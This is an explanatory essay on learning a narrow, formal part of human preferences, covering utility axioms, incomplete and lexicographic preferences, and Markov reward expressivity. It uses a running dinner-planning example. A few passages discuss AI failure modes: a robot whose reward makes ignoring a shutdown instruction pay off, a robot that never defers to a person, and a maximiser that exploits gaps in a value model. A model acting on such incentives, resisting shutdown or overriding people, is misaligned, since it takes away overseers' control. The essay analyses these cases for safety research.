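# Learning a narrow, formal part of human preferences first

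## What it means to start with a small part of preference

Value learning is a branch of AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence act as people intend. In value learning, a machine infers what people want from evidence such as their choices, their answers to questions or their demonstrations of a task. The alternative is for a programmer to write the goal down. Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* gives the usual reason for avoiding this: even small errors in a written goal can lead to bad results, whereas machine learning is good at using data to pick the correct hypothesis out of a vast number. A learner still needs a target, and "what a person wants" is vague. Some researchers therefore propose to start with a *fragment*, a small part of the notion of preference that is stated exactly, have a machine learn it, and extend it from there.

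### Why everyday preference is a hard target

Suppose a program plans dinners for a woman named Ana. In *Defining the ways human values are messy*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) lists four problems with human values that would make this difficult. They are contradictory where people hold firm opinions that conflict, as when Ana enjoys rich food but also wants to get thin. They are underdefined where people have no strong opinion and their answers depend on how a question is phrased. This often happens with new technologies, such as laboratory-grown meat, which Ana may never have thought about. They are changeable because social pressure, a new role in life or new information can shift them, mostly, Armstrong suspects, without the person noticing. And they are manipulable because a capable person, or potentially an advanced AI, can exploit weaknesses in human thinking to push them in a chosen direction.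 A commenter on the post objected that some of this isn't messy, since someone who gains weight, falls ill and then ranks health above food has simply learned something. That seems right, but it makes the program's job harder, because it must now distinguish learning from other changes in Ana's values.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people's answers change. Participants read descriptions of two hypothetical kidney patients and chose which should get the only available kidney. Every session included the same six comparisons, each shown twice, with the order shuffled. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks, answers to the same comparison changed about 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. All 404 had passed the attention checks, so carelessness is a less likely explanation.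 But they were only a third of those who passed, and people who come back for a third session may be more consistent than the rest.

Some answers may reflect no preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined ratings of the kind developers use to tune language models (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They still expect people to have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better than another. The problem is concentrated in abstract, unfamiliar or value-laden judgements. Much of the alignment literature overlooks it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed 94 papers and found that most never define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in.

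### The basic definitions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) sets out a standard formal treatment of preference. A preference is someone's comparison of two things, as when Ana prefers curry to soup. The basic relation is "at least as good as", written ≽. Ana strictly prefers curry if curry ≽ soup holds and soup ≽ curry does not. She is indifferent if both hold. If neither holds, the two dinners are incomparable for her, which is different from indifference. A *preference relation* is the rule that determines which pairs ≽ holds for.

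*Completeness* is the assumption that for any two options X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, so no two options are incomparable. People often lack complete preferences and often do not need them. If Ana knows that she prefers curry to everything else on the menu, she can leave the rest unranked. The encyclopedia distinguishes three kinds of gap. In the first, Ana has not reflected yet but would reach one particular answer if she did. In the second, she could reach any of several answers, and nothing determines which. In the third, the gap may never close because the considerations have no common basis for comparison, as in the entry's example of a choice between the destruction of the pyramids and the extinction of the giant panda. Further questions help a learner in the first case, but in the second, asking may itself create the preference.

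*Transitivity* requires that if curry ≽ soup and soup ≽ pizza, then curry ≽ pizza. The best-known argument for it is the money pump. Suppose Ana prefers curry to soup, soup to pizza and pizza to curry, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. Holding curry, she pays for pizza, then for soup, then for curry again. She ends up with her original dinner and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. The argument also assumes that, however many swaps she has made, she values the next swap more than some sum of money.

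A *utility function* u gives each option a number so that u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X ≽ Y. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so a person whose preferences have gaps or cycles has no utility function in this sense. Armstrong likewise notes that utility functions put everything in a total order, which preferences need not do. In some cases only the order of the numbers matters, but in others their spacing matters too, and choices between gambles reveal it. Suppose Ana's utilities for curry, soup and pizza are 10, 9 and 0. A coin toss between curry and pizza has an average utility of 5, so she should take the soup. If the soup's utility were 1 instead, the order would be the same, but she should take the toss.

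Choosing a series of dinners calls for a model of step-by-step choice, such as a *Markov decision process*. It has states (what is in Ana's fridge, what she ate last night), actions (what to cook), probabilities for the next state given the present state and action, and a *reward function* that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the present state and action. A *policy* specifies what to do in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards, often with later rewards counted for less. Suppose curry has a reward of 3 and soup a reward of 2, with 2 subtracted for repeating last night's dish. Over four evenings, if Ana ate neither dish the night before, curry every night totals 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6, while alternating curry and soup totals 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 10. A program that had learned only that Ana likes curry better than soup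 would have picked the worse policy.

People also slip. The usual model of their slips is the *logistic choice rule*:

P(Ana picks X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(X) − u(Y)))

Ana picks each option half the time when their utilities are equal. If X is better by 1, she picks it about 73% of the time; a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Researchers call this the Bradley-Terry model for pairs of options and Boltzmann rationality for actions. Keswani and colleagues use an equivalent form, in which the logarithm of the odds equals the difference between two patients' scores. Researchers can use the rule to infer how strong a preference is from how consistently she chooses. If she picks curry over soup nine times in ten, the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. Only the gap matters, so adding 5 to every utility would not change how often she picks each option.

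All of this holds only if the slips have that form. A person who picks X 75% of the time may have a weak preference for X, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that reading for many cases. But the same percentage can come from someone with no preference, or from someone whose answers follow the wording or the order of presentation, and the rule alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. A fixed utility function with random slips also doesn't account for everything in the kidney study. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, and the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were.

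### Ways to narrow the notion

One can make the target smaller by shortening the list of options. Ana's ranking of three named dinners captures only part of her preferences, and the program can't learn from it where she would rank a fourth. The Effective Altruism Forum post *distinctions when discussing utility functions* gives similar examples, such as a number for how valuable each project on a fixed list seemed. It treats such partial utility functions as far more harmless than the utility function people imagine an advanced AI maximising.

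Another restriction keeps the options and varies one feature at a time, as when Ana compares the same curry at six euros and at nine. Philosophers call the result a *ceteris paribus* preference, meaning that everything else is held equal. Ana can answer such questions easily, but her answers leave out trade-offs between features and can form a cycle. The following example is adapted from one about boxes of Christmas ornaments in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Ana prefers the first curry to the second because its rice is better, and she finds their sauces and vegetables equally good. She prefers the second to the third on sauce alone, and the third to the first on vegetables alone. This cycle can occur because she may judge two things equally good despite a small difference between them. The third curry's rice seems as good to her as the first's and as good as the second's, although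 she can tell those two apart.

A program can also limit itself to one person's preferences at one moment, such as Ana's on Tuesday at six. This sets aside disagreement between people and change over time. However, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a snapshot of changing preferences may misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments. Ana is hungry on Tuesday at six, for example, so what she wants then may reflect her hunger rather than those commitments.

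Another option is to learn only the order of someone's preferences, such as which dinner they like better, and not how much better. The economist Vilfredo Pareto argued early in the twentieth century that nobody could measure amounts of pleasure accurately, and that social scientists should therefore keep to rankings. As the coin toss between curry and pizza showed, a ranking of options without risk cannot settle choices that involve it.

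The last restriction is on the kind of aim the program learns. It can learn that Ana wants dinner by seven with no peanuts in it, without trying to learn what she wants from her life. Researchers usually mean this restriction when they speak of "narrow" value learning, though they don't all use the word the same way.

### Two meanings of "narrow"

The distinction between ambitious and narrow value learning comes from Paul Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, which describes them as two ends of a spectrum. An ambitious learner learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. It could keep pursuing her goals after her death, and over months or years it might adopt subgoals radically different from hers if it judged that they served her real aims better. A narrow learner learns the subgoals and instrumental values (things she wants for the sake of something else) that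 she is acting on now. Christiano's examples are scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone and fixing a bug in a program without introducing new ones. A narrow learner may correct her mistakes, but only those she would recognise as mistakes.

Shah (2019), in *What is narrow value learning?*, defines a narrow value learner as a system that produces the behaviour people want in a limited domain and is not expected to handle novel circumstances. It need not represent preferences internally. The domain can be small, such as what food someone likes, or large, such as her life goals and how to reach them. As the domain grows to include every possible situation, the narrow learner comes to resemble an ambitious one. Shah describes ambitious value learning as an attempt to define good behaviour through an explicit utility function learned from people, even if computing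 that behaviour would take unlimited resources.

Suppose a program watches Ana cook for a year and then copies her. It predicts what she would make tonight and makes it, without estimating her goals. The two definitions classify this program differently. Under Shah's definition, it is doing the simplest form of narrow value learning. A commenter on his post pointed out that it doesn't count under Christiano's definition, because the program learns no goals. Shah agreed that the definitions differ but argued that both refer to the same thing, because a program that copied someone accurately enough to work well would have to learn their goals in the process.

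Another comment in the same discussion shows that this reply is not quite enough for weak learners. In a version of its example set in Ana's kitchen, she makes curry half the time and soufflé half the time, and the program can reproduce only the curry. A program that copies her serves curry on half the evenings and something strange on the others. A program that infers rewards from her behavior would infer that curry is acceptable, since Ana makes it, and serve it every night.

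### Starting small, and the case against it

Christiano argues that ambitious value learning needs answers to questions that people cannot answer themselves. People are uncertain how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and they answer simple questions about it inconsistently. He doubts that in many such cases there is any unified "what I want" to find. He also knows of no method that would settle decisions about population ethics or unforeseen technologies, even with unlimited computing power. Narrow value learning looks more tractable and bears on problems that engineers already have.

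Behavioural evidence also supports this, though indirectly. Keswani and colleagues found that answers were most stable when seven of a patient's eight features favoured one side and one favoured the other. Answers were less stable when two features favoured each side and four were equal, even though fewer features varied, so simplicity alone did not make answers stable. Conflict between the features seems to have made them less stable. Varying only one feature removes that conflict, which is a reason to expect stable answers, although none of the six repeated comparisons did this. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a rating can generally be trusted when raters share an understanding of the question, they already hold stable views, and the format does not distort the answer. Someone who is free to choose which part of preference to learn first can choose one that meets these conditions.

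Christiano also thinks that narrow learning goes further than it first appears. A machine might learn instrumental goals such as "remaining in effective control of the AI systems I deploy", and people assisted by narrow systems might carry out very sophisticated plans. But he grants that a sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than humans can, that people will want to use that ability, and that it is not clear whether anything short of the ambitious approach would let them do so safely.

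Armstrong starts from that worry in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018). Under the heading "Adequate versus elegant", he complains that people have tried to resolve human values too well. Some produce a complete account that ignores vast parts of what humans value, such as hedonic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and suffering. Others analyse a tiny part thoroughly, as in the papers on the trolley problem, the puzzle about diverting a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several. He holds that an incomplete account cannot guide an AI. He would rather have one that covers everything and is merely adequate, meaning that it must not lead to disaster by the person's current values. A strongly held value must also strongly influence the result, unless the person's other values weigh heavily against it.

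In Armstrong's worked example, someone likes bacon and wants to stay slim. The program weights each desire by how strongly the person holds and endorses it, adds the two up, and looks for the level of indulgence with the highest total. Then liposuction (surgical removal of fat) becomes available at no cost. Eating bacon every day and having the operation would fully satisfy both desires. The person has never thought about liposuction, so it has zero weight in the total, and a program that maximises the total chooses the surgery. Such gaps worry Armstrong because a maximiser treats a missing value as zero.

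Armstrong proposes estimating the weight the person would give to avoiding liposuction after reflection, averaged over futures in which the person forms a view without undue influence from the AI. But the person will turn against the operation if the description begins with lazy people who cheat, and in favour of it if the description begins with efficient people who optimise. The estimate therefore depends on which futures count, and Armstrong concedes that this definition is vitally important and not yet established. The account covers all of a person's values, but it relies on a term about as vague as the notion it was supposed to replace.

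The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The liposuction case requires both an incomplete total and a program free to do anything that raises it. A narrow learner in Christiano's sense does not pursue short-term goals wildly different from the person's own, so it would not book surgery for someone who asked for dinner. Armstrong's objection is serious against giving a powerful optimiser part of a person's preferences as if it were all of them, but much weaker against using that part as a starting point. His own later work builds on what he calls partial preferences, which are comparisons along a single axis within a person's mental model.

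The usefulness of a fragment depends on whether it is exact, whether a machine can learn it, and whether it can be extended. It is exact if, for any pair of dinners, its definition settles whether the pair is covered and what it means to prefer one of them. A machine must be able to learn it from evidence that people can actually supply, such as a few hundred answers from Ana, rather than from unlimited data or direct access to her thoughts. Extending it means applying it to dinners, people and decisions outside the fragment, and it matters what added assumptions that requires. Comparisons of the same curry at two prices do well on the first two criteria but poorly on the third, since Ana's wish to pay less for the same dish does not show how many more euros she would pay for a better one.

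## Theorems on which preferences a number can represent

If Ana's preferences obey certain rules, her answers to some small sets of questions reveal far more about her other preferences than comparisons of one curry at two prices do. In the classic result of this kind, published in 1947, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated four rules, or axioms, for preferences over gambles. They proved that anyone who obeys all four ranks gambles by the average of a single number assigned to each outcome.

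### The four axioms

A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as curry with probability 0.9 and pizza with probability 0.1. Write p, q and r for lotteries, and αp + (1 − α)q for the lottery that leads to p with probability α and to q otherwise. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the axioms in this form:

- Completeness: for all p and q, p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
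- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Independence: for any α from 0 up to but not including 1, αp + (1 − α)q ≽ αp + (1 − α)r exactly when q ≽ r.
- Continuity: if p ≽ q ≽ r, then αp + (1 − α)r ≈ q for some α between 0 and 1, where ≈ means indifference.

Completeness and transitivity now apply to lotteries as well as dinners. Independence means that the ranking of two lotteries doesn't depend on what they have in common. If Ana would rather have soup than pizza, she would also rather toss a coin between curry and soup than between curry and pizza. Continuity means that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another, so some gamble between the best and the worst of three dinners is exactly as good as the middle one.

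Ana's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u for which she always ranks lotteries by their average utility. The function is unique except for its scale and origin, so we can replace u with au + b, where a > 0, just as we can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Suppose Ana ranks curry above soup and soup above pizza. Since scale and origin are free, we can set u(curry) = 10 and u(pizza) = 0. If she says that a 90% chance of curry, with pizza otherwise, is exactly as good as soup for certain, then u(soup) = 9. That answer also determines how she should choose between gambles she has never considered. For example, a coin toss between soup and pizza has an average utility of 4.5, while a 40% chance of curry, with pizza otherwise, has an average of 4, so she should take the coin toss.

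This follows from the axioms. Soup is exactly as good to her as a 90% chance of curry, so by independence she can replace the soup with that gamble. The coin toss then becomes a 45% chance of curry, which she prefers to a 40% chance. Doubling every utility and adding 5 gives averages of 14 and 13, so her choice stays the same.

On a menu of n dinners with a known best and worst, n − 2 such answers determine how she ranks every possible lottery over the menu. This fragment of her preferences is therefore exact, needs few questions and covers infinitely many new comparisons, but it doesn't cover dinners that aren't on the menu.

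### Without completeness, a set of utility functions

Theorists have doubted completeness from the start. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that Leonard Savage discussed in 1954 how hard it is to distinguish indifference from incompleteness, and that Robert Aumann, Truman Bewley and Michael Mandler later argued that rationality does not require complete preferences. The usual defence of completeness, that people do eventually choose, shows only that their choices are complete. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) points out that it is natural to think that preferences in the psychological sense have gaps, while preferences defined by what someone chooses do not.

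Without the completeness axiom, a set of utility functions can replace the single one. Ana finds X at least as good as Y exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every u in the set. If some functions rank X higher and others rank Y higher, the two options are incomparable. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to Aumann's 1962 work and credit Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok with showing in 2004 that the other axioms can be kept.

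Say Ana judges a dinner by its taste and by how well she sleeps afterwards, and cannot weigh one against the other. Curry scores 10 on taste and 0 on sleep, while soup scores 4 on both, so she cannot rank them. This is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose a one-euro discount raises both of a dinner's scores by 0.1. If Ana were indifferent, a discount on the curry would make her choose it. But the discounted curry, at (10.1, 0.1), still scores lower than soup on sleep, so she still cannot rank them. A learner can therefore use small discounts to tell indifference from an inability to rank, which look the same in a single answer.

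This representation has an odd consequence for gambles. Ana can rank neither curry nor salad against soup. Yet a coin toss between curry and salad averages (5, 5), which beats the soup's (4, 4) on both counts, so she must prefer the toss, even though it is certain to give her a dinner she does not prefer to soup. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* calls the principle she violates Negative Dominance: if someone prefers one lottery to another, they should prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The paper proves that this principle and independence cannot both hold once preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options. One possible defence is that, before the coin lands, the toss does better on both of Ana's concerns, so she has a reason to choose it even though she will have no reason to be pleased with the result. Still,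 replacing the single number with a set of utility functions is more questionable than it first appears.

The mathematics also becomes harder if a learner must infer Ana's probabilities along with her utilities. *The shape of incomplete preferences* explains that dropping completeness from the standard axioms for this case does not give a convenient set of probability and utility pairs. The usual assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world becomes too weak, so the paper replaces it with a stronger one.

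### Without continuity, an ordered list of numbers

Now suppose Ana has a severe peanut allergy and considers any risk of an attack, however small, worse than any dull dinner. She prefers curry to soup and soup to an attack. A gamble between curry and an attack is worse than soup if the probability of curry is below 1, and better than soup if it is exactly 1. No probability makes the gamble and soup equally good, so continuity fails.

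Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that when the other three axioms hold, utilities become lists of numbers ordered *lexicographically*, like words in a dictionary. The first entry in which two lists differ decides which ranks higher. For Ana, the first entry could be the probability of avoiding an attack and the second the average taste. Restaurant curry at (0.999, 10) then ranks below home-made soup at (1, 4). No single number can reproduce such an order. The list is also less uniquely determined than a single utility, since adding any multiple of a higher-priority entry to a lower-priority one also leaves the ranking unchanged.

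Shakerinava and colleagues extended Hausner's theorem to sequences of events by adding a condition they call memorylessness. Under this condition, past events do not affect how an agent ranks possible futures, except that after some events the future no longer matters to it. In their example, an agent takes four steps, and leaving certain states carries a one-in-ten chance of disaster. The agent gives up a high reward to take a safer route, but goes for the reward when two routes are equally risky. The researchers also proved that optimal policies in this setting keep many convenient properties of ordinary optimal policies, whereas policies that maximise one reward subject to limits on others do not.

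Strict priority is a demanding condition for everyday values. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) observe in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that driving always carries some chance of killing a person, so a robot that put "do not kill" strictly first might refuse to fetch coffee by car. Ana's rule has the same problem. If no meal is entirely free of risk, tiny differences in risk will decide almost every dinner, and taste will almost never count.

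Benavoli and colleagues think the ordering suits a narrower case, an instruction to shut down. Suppose a robot gets a bonus of 100 for obeying such an instruction and up to 10 for each task it completes. If it can complete more than ten tasks, it can score higher by ignoring the instruction. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed for this to happen, and an infinite bonus makes it impossible to rank the tasks, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 8. A pair of numbers, with obedience first and task value second, avoids both problems. They also argue that a robot would struggle to learn this layered utility from examples of someone's preferences, and that it is more sensible for designers to specify the first entry exactly and have the robot learn only the second.

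### Rewards over time

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied which goals a reward function can express, including goals defined as a set of acceptable policies. According to Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, a reward function expresses such a set if every acceptable policy has a strictly higher value from the starting state than every unacceptable one. The reward must be *Markov*, so it cannot depend on the earlier history. The 2021 paper proves that for some sets of acceptable policies, no such reward function exists.

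A small example proves this. Ana's program cooks her lunch and dinner. It has two states, lunchtime and dinnertime, which alternate regardless of what it cooks, and two actions, curry and soup. Ana accepts any policy that makes the two meals different, so curry–soup and soup–curry are acceptable, while curry–curry and soup–soup are not.

Let L and D be the total weight of all future lunches and dinners, with later meals counted for less if one likes. These weights are the same under every policy, because cooking does not affect which meal comes next. If r is the reward, the four policies have these values:

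V(curry–soup) = L·r(lunch, curry) + D·r(dinner, soup)

V(soup–curry) = L·r(lunch, soup) + D·r(dinner, curry)

V(curry–curry) = L·r(lunch, curry) + D·r(dinner, curry)

V(soup–soup) = L·r(lunch, soup) + D·r(dinner, soup)

The values of the acceptable pair and those of the unacceptable pair have the same sum, because both sums contain the same four terms. But if each acceptable policy were worth more than each unacceptable one, the acceptable pair would have the larger sum. So no reward of this form works. It scores each meal separately, while Ana cares about a relation between meals.

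Abel and Ho restate the theorem informally as holding in any finite environment, which is slightly too strong because, with only one state, one can reward the acceptable actions. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) describe a different way for rewards to fail. No reward can separate two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches, although someone may care what the program would do there.

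Making the optimal policies exactly match the acceptable ones is harder still. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that a reward can do this only when the acceptable policies are exactly those that follow a separate list of permitted actions for each state. The reward is then 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others. Ana permits both dishes at both meals, so her lists would allow curry twice a day. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

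The lunch problem can be solved in at least two ways. One is to add information to the state, and Bowling and colleagues report that a simple construction of this kind resolves the counterexample. If the state includes the previous meal, the program can get a reward for serving something different. The earlier model of Ana's dinners did this by recording last night's dish and subtracting 2 for a repeat. Another way is to use several rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) proved that a reward made of several numbers can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. For Ana, one could count curries and soups separately and accept a policy only if it serves some of each.

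Either way, someone has to know what was missing. Abel and colleagues help by providing polynomial-time algorithms that build a suitable reward or correctly report that none exists. A designer who can write down the acceptable policies can thus check whether a reward will fit them before asking a machine to learn one.

### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues showed that a Markov reward can represent a person's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, *temporal indifference*. They allowed policies that depend on the whole history, and they took preferring one policy to another to mean that, from some point on, the person always prefers the first policy's outcomes.

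The fifth axiom concerns delay. In the version for a fixed discount γ that Shakerinava and colleagues give, let e be one event and let S and T be two sequences of events. Ana must be indifferent between these lotteries:

- e followed by S with probability 1/(1 + γ), or T alone with probability γ/(1 + γ)
- e followed by T with probability 1/(1 + γ), or S alone with probability γ/(1 + γ)

If a reward represents her preferences, placing e in front of a sequence worth V produces a sequence worth r(e) + γV. Both lotteries then have expected value (r(e) + γV(S) + γV(T)) / (1 + γ), so she must be indifferent between them. The harder half of the theorem is showing that the five axioms together are also sufficient for such a reward to exist.

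Ana's taste for variety violates the fifth axiom. Take γ = 1, so that both lotteries are coin tosses, and let e be curry, S another curry and T soup. One toss gives her either two curries or one soup, and the other gives her either curry then soup or just one curry. With the earlier rewards of 3 for curry, 2 for soup and 2 less for a repeat, the averages are 3 and 4, so she prefers the second toss, but the axiom requires her to be indifferent. If the program records "fresh curry" and "repeated curry" as different events, both tosses average 3 and the violation disappears, even though Ana's tastes haven't changed. So a failed axiom can be a sign that the program has left out something she cares about.

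Sometimes the state leaves out a running total. If Ana wants to spend between 40 and 50 euros on food this week, tonight's best dinner depends on what she has spent so far, which she can't work out from the contents of her fridge. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) add such a total to the state in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* and call it *stock*. Policies that depend only on the state and the stock can then be optimal for many goals about the distribution of total reward, such as keeping the total near a target. A single agent they trained on the video game Pong could aim for different specific scores within a range.

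### Can a trader exploit incomplete preferences?

One argument for completeness is that gaps in people's preferences, like cycles, let a trader take advantage of them. Suppose Ana holds a voucher for the discounted curry. A trader offers her soup for it, and she agrees because she cannot rank the two. He then offers her full-price curry for the soup. She cannot rank those two either, so she agrees again. She never accepted a swap she thought was worse, but she ends up with the same curry and one euro less.

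*Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) calls completeness a strong assumption and remarks that transitivity is enough to rule out money pumps. But the paper also assumes completeness, so its remark doesn't settle Ana's case. Her preferences contain no cycle, but her willingness to swap whenever she has no preference against it ruins her.

But Ana can refuse any option that is worse than one she has already given up. Having given up the discounted curry, she refuses the full-price one, so the trader's plan fails even though the gap in her preferences remains. This rule requires her to remember past offers. Whether she accepts full-price curry for soup now depends on what she held before, so an observer who records only the two dinners on offer will think she is inconsistent. These drawbacks seem minor. The argument gives Ana a reason to consider her earlier options when she chooses, but it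 does not show that she must be able to rank curry against soup.

It does make trouble for anyone who wants to learn from what she buys. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) defines how much money someone could extract from a buyer, given a record of prices and purchases. If the buyer chose bundle xᵗ at prices pᵗ on day t, and σ is a reshuffling of the days, the amount is

Σ pᵗ · (xᵗ − x^σ(t))

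Each day the trader sells the buyer what she bought that day and buys from her what she chose on another day. Suppose Ana bought curry for 8 euros when soup cost 5, and later bought soup when both cost 6. On the first day the trader sells her curry for 8 and buys soup from her for 5. On the second he sells her soup for 6 and buys curry from her for 6. He ends up 3 euros ahead with his stock unchanged. The paper proposes the most a trader could gain this way as a measure of how far a buyer is from someone for whom each good has a fixed worth in money. But Ana could make the same purchases with no trader involved, because of a gap in her preferences between curry and soup, a slip, or a change of taste.

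### When the program makes Ana choose

Benavoli and colleagues think forcing people to rank options they cannot compare is a safety problem. In their model, a robot learns a person's utilities from her comparisons and then considers a new option. It can act at once, do nothing, or defer to her, in which case she allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's payoff is her utility.

If the person never makes mistakes, deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives, because she will pick the better option. If she does make mistakes and the robot is certain of her utilities, deferring is never best, because it can only add her mistakes. If she makes mistakes and the robot is uncertain, the best choice depends on whether her knowledge outweighs her mistakes. The paper checked this with 1,000 simulated people, each of whom supplied 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept a single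 best estimate of the utilities, with no measure of uncertainty, never deferred.

Suppose Ana must now choose between curry and soup. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she combines her two utilities with a weight w on taste that varies a little from one occasion to the next. Curry then totals 10w and soup 4, so she picks curry whenever w is above 0.4. If her weight is usually near 0.4, she will choose curry on some days and soup on others. These answers are not mistakes, but they look like slips to the robot, so a robot that is also certain of her utilities will never defer to her. If she may answer that she cannot compare the two, the earlier result holds again, and deferring is never dominated as long as she does not slip.

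The paper's title claims that AI safety *requires* incomplete preferences, which seems stronger than what the proofs support. An uncertain robot may still defer to Ana after forcing her to choose, but it is no longer guaranteed to. "Never dominated" is also weaker than "best", and where the options are incomparable for Ana, the robot has no ranking to act on either. The account plausibly predicts that a person's answers will vary most where their concerns conflict. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues fits this prediction, though varying weights are only one possible explanation.

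Drago and colleagues developed a method that learns from the answer "cannot compare". The person looks at two courses of action and says that the first is better, that the second is better, that they are equally good, or that she cannot compare them. For two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the differences in utility between X and Y. Each answer gets a score:

- X is better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- Y is better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
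- equally good: α
- cannot compare: κ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β

The probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to its score. The constants α and β set how readily the person gives the last two answers, and κ sets how sensitive she is to conflict. With a single objective and without those two answers, the model reduces to the logistic choice rule. The differences for curry against soup are 6 and −4. With the constants from their experiment (α = 1, β = 0, κ = 0.5), Ana would say "cannot compare" about 86% of the time, "curry" and "equally good" about 7% each, and "soup" about 1%. If curry were better by 6 on both objectives, she would say "curry" 99% of the time.

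A fourth answer gives the learner more information but makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues proved that, with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly for large and small differences gives a convex fitting problem, so an ordinary search can stop at a solution that is not the best. For two objectives, they found a way to compute the best fit. They also showed that, if utilities are linear in known features and κ is known, unlimited and sufficiently varied answers would reveal two objectives, except for which is which. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of utilities would still produce exactly the same answers. The sum of the utilities is recoverable in every case, so a policy that is best for the sum can still be found.

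In their small experiment, a simulated agent walks on a five-by-five grid. Its objectives are to reach a corner and to reach the top row, with avoiding obstacles as an optional third. In each of ten runs, the learner received 5,000 comparisons of 20-step walks. With two objectives, it recovered the reward for the corner almost exactly and the pattern of the reward for the top row up to a constant. With three, part of the penalty for obstacles appeared in the rewards it learned for the other two, as the theory predicts. A program, rather than people, answered the questions using the same model that the learner assumed, and the learner was given the correct value of κ and the correct number of objectives. The experiment therefore illustrates the mathematics but leaves open whether people say "cannot compare" in the way the model describes.

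### Whether people satisfy the axioms

Every theorem here has the form "preferences with these properties are the ones that this kind of number can represent". Only observation, not the theorems, can show whether Ana's preferences have those properties, and some of the properties are hard to test even then.

A forced choice cannot refute completeness, because it always produces an answer. No finite number of answers can refute continuity either. If Ana refuses a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of an allergic attack, she might still accept one with a one-in-a-billion chance. Transitivity and independence are easier to refute, because a cycle directly contradicts transitivity and a reversal directly contradicts independence. But people make mistakes, so a single cycle may be just a mistake, and we need a model of mistakes, such as the logistic rule, before we can judge how many cycles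 are too many.

Some theorists read the axioms as standards for how people ought to choose, so they treat a violation as an error that a learner may correct. It would be risky for a program to correct every violation. Ana, for example, violated temporal indifference because she likes variety, and a program that corrected her would serve her curry every night.

A small fragment is at least practical to check. With curry, soup and pizza, Ana's single answer of 90% predicts her choice in every other gamble over the three. Before relying on that number, a designer can test whether it fits her other answers by asking her about some of those gambles, such as the coin toss between soup and pizza against the 40% chance of curry, and repeating them on another day.

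## Formal languages for "other things being equal"

Asking about gambles gives a number for every dinner but takes nearly one question per dinner, which is fine for a menu of three. If a meal has ten features, such as main course, wine and dessert, with two options for each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible meals, and nobody will answer 1,022 questions. People more often state preferences about features, such as "I prefer white wine to red". Logicians and computer scientists have developed exact languages for such statements.

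### What the speaker is committed to

"I prefer a dog to a cat" has several readings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because a person can have both. It may mean that having a dog and no cat is better than having a cat and no dog. If the speaker already has a cat, it may mean that having both is better than having only the cat. Sören Halldén in 1957 and Georg Henrik von Wright in 1963 proposed the first complete logics for statements like this. Von Wright compared two states of affairs while holding the rest of the world fixed, which is the ceteris paribus reading.

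The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson illustrated this reading with an example about tables, which Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) quote in *CP-nets*. When he told his wife that a round table was better than a square one, he meant better than a square one of much the same height, wood, finish and price, not that every round table was better than every square one.

Computer scientists took up the idea because they wanted programs to reason about what people want. In *A Logic of Relative Desire*, Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) remarked that many researchers had formalised rational belief, while rational desire had attracted little attention. Their logic resembles von Wright's but supports more complicated inferences. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) argued that goals alone are not enough for choosing actions, and defined goals in terms of preferences. For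 example, the goal "dinner by seven" doesn't tell a program whether Ana would accept a ten-minute delay for a better curry. As a ceteris paribus preference, the goal means only that any given dinner is better on time than late.

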